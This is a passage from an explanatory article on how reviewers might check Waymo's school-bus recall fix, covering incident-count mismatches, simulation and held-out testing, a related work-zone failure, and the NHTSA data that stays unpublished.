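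A reviewer can start by comparing the company's explanation with the full list of incidents. In its school-bus filing, Waymo tied 12 citations from between September 25 and November 14, 2025 to the conflict between the two aims. By December 5, Austin's school district knew of 20 incidents and Atlanta's knew of six, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Some of the other 14 incidents may not have led to citations, but Austin alone had issued 20, so at least eight of the cited incidents had a different cause, or one that Waymo had not yet identified.

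The Atlanta incident that prompted NHTSA's investigation also fits the explanation poorly. The car came out of a side street beside the bus, crossed in front of it near students getting off, and turned left around it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a car that failed to stop and remain stopped, while the recall covers cars that had stopped or were stopping and then moved off. These mismatches were visible by January 2026 and were a reason to expect more violations after the repair.

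The reviewer should next ask the developer to switch the suspected cause on and off. In simulation, a car with the new prediction method and the old ranking should move off too early. With the new ranking, it should stay where it is, even when engineers make the software predict that the bus is about to leave. If the failure doesn't appear with the old ranking and disappear with the new one, the developer has probably misidentified the cause.

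Testing on new examples is equally important. If engineers adjusted a learned component using recordings from Austin, they should test it on incidents from Atlanta that they kept out of training. They should also vary the direction of approach, the pattern of the lights, the number of lanes and the behavior of nearby drivers. A car that passes only the original scenes may have learned to handle only one street. The tests should also include remote assistants, who sometimes give deliberately wrong answers, because the driving software is only part of the system that decides when the car moves.

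The same kind of flaw may also cause a different failure elsewhere. The school-bus and work-zone filings both describe software that prioritized a secondary aim over staying out of a dangerous place. The aim was to avoid impeding a bus in the first case and to avoid other freeway hazards in the second. Waymo doesn't say that the two priorities share any code. But a reviewer who read the school-bus filing in December 2025 could have asked for a list of every aim that can override a stop or a closure, and a test of each. That might have exposed the freeway problem before seven cars drove between the cones.

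Finally, the developer should state in advance how often the failure will occur after the update, then count both the failures and the situations in which they could have occurred. If failures continue at a lower rate, the repair may have removed one cause and left another. If they stop in one city but continue in the next, the engineers have probably fixed only the specific cases they worked on.

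### The evidence that stays unpublished

NHTSA's December 2025 letter to Waymo is a good list of what a reviewer needs. The agency asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version it was running in each incident. It also requested video of any remote assistance, the paths the software had predicted for other road users, and the results of every relevant test and simulation. NHTSA can heavily fine a company that doesn't answer.

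Little of this is public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the query's opening document, reports that NHTSA marks both the manufacturer's count of incidents and the total as confidential. Outsiders know that most incidents came after the repair, but not whether that means six out of ten or 60 out of 100. The summary lists eight citations from Austin, where the district had documented many more, and Bot Mutiny could not explain the difference.

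The most important missing figure is how often Waymo's cars encountered school buses. Austin issued more than 7,000 citations to all drivers, and Waymo received 24 of them, or about 0.3%. If Waymo's cars made up 1% of the traffic that met school buses, they broke the law less often than human drivers did. If they made up 0.1%, they broke it more than three times as often. Waymo's safety board reviewed rates of illegal passing by human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the filing contains neither those rates nor Waymo's own, so outsiders cannot check Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers around school buses.

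For remote assistance, the public would need to know how many requests the cars send, how often the answers are wrong, and how often a car acts on a wrong answer. For work zones, it would need to know how many the cars passed correctly and how many they entered, before and after the June update. Waymo could publish these totals without revealing how its software works or identifying any passenger.
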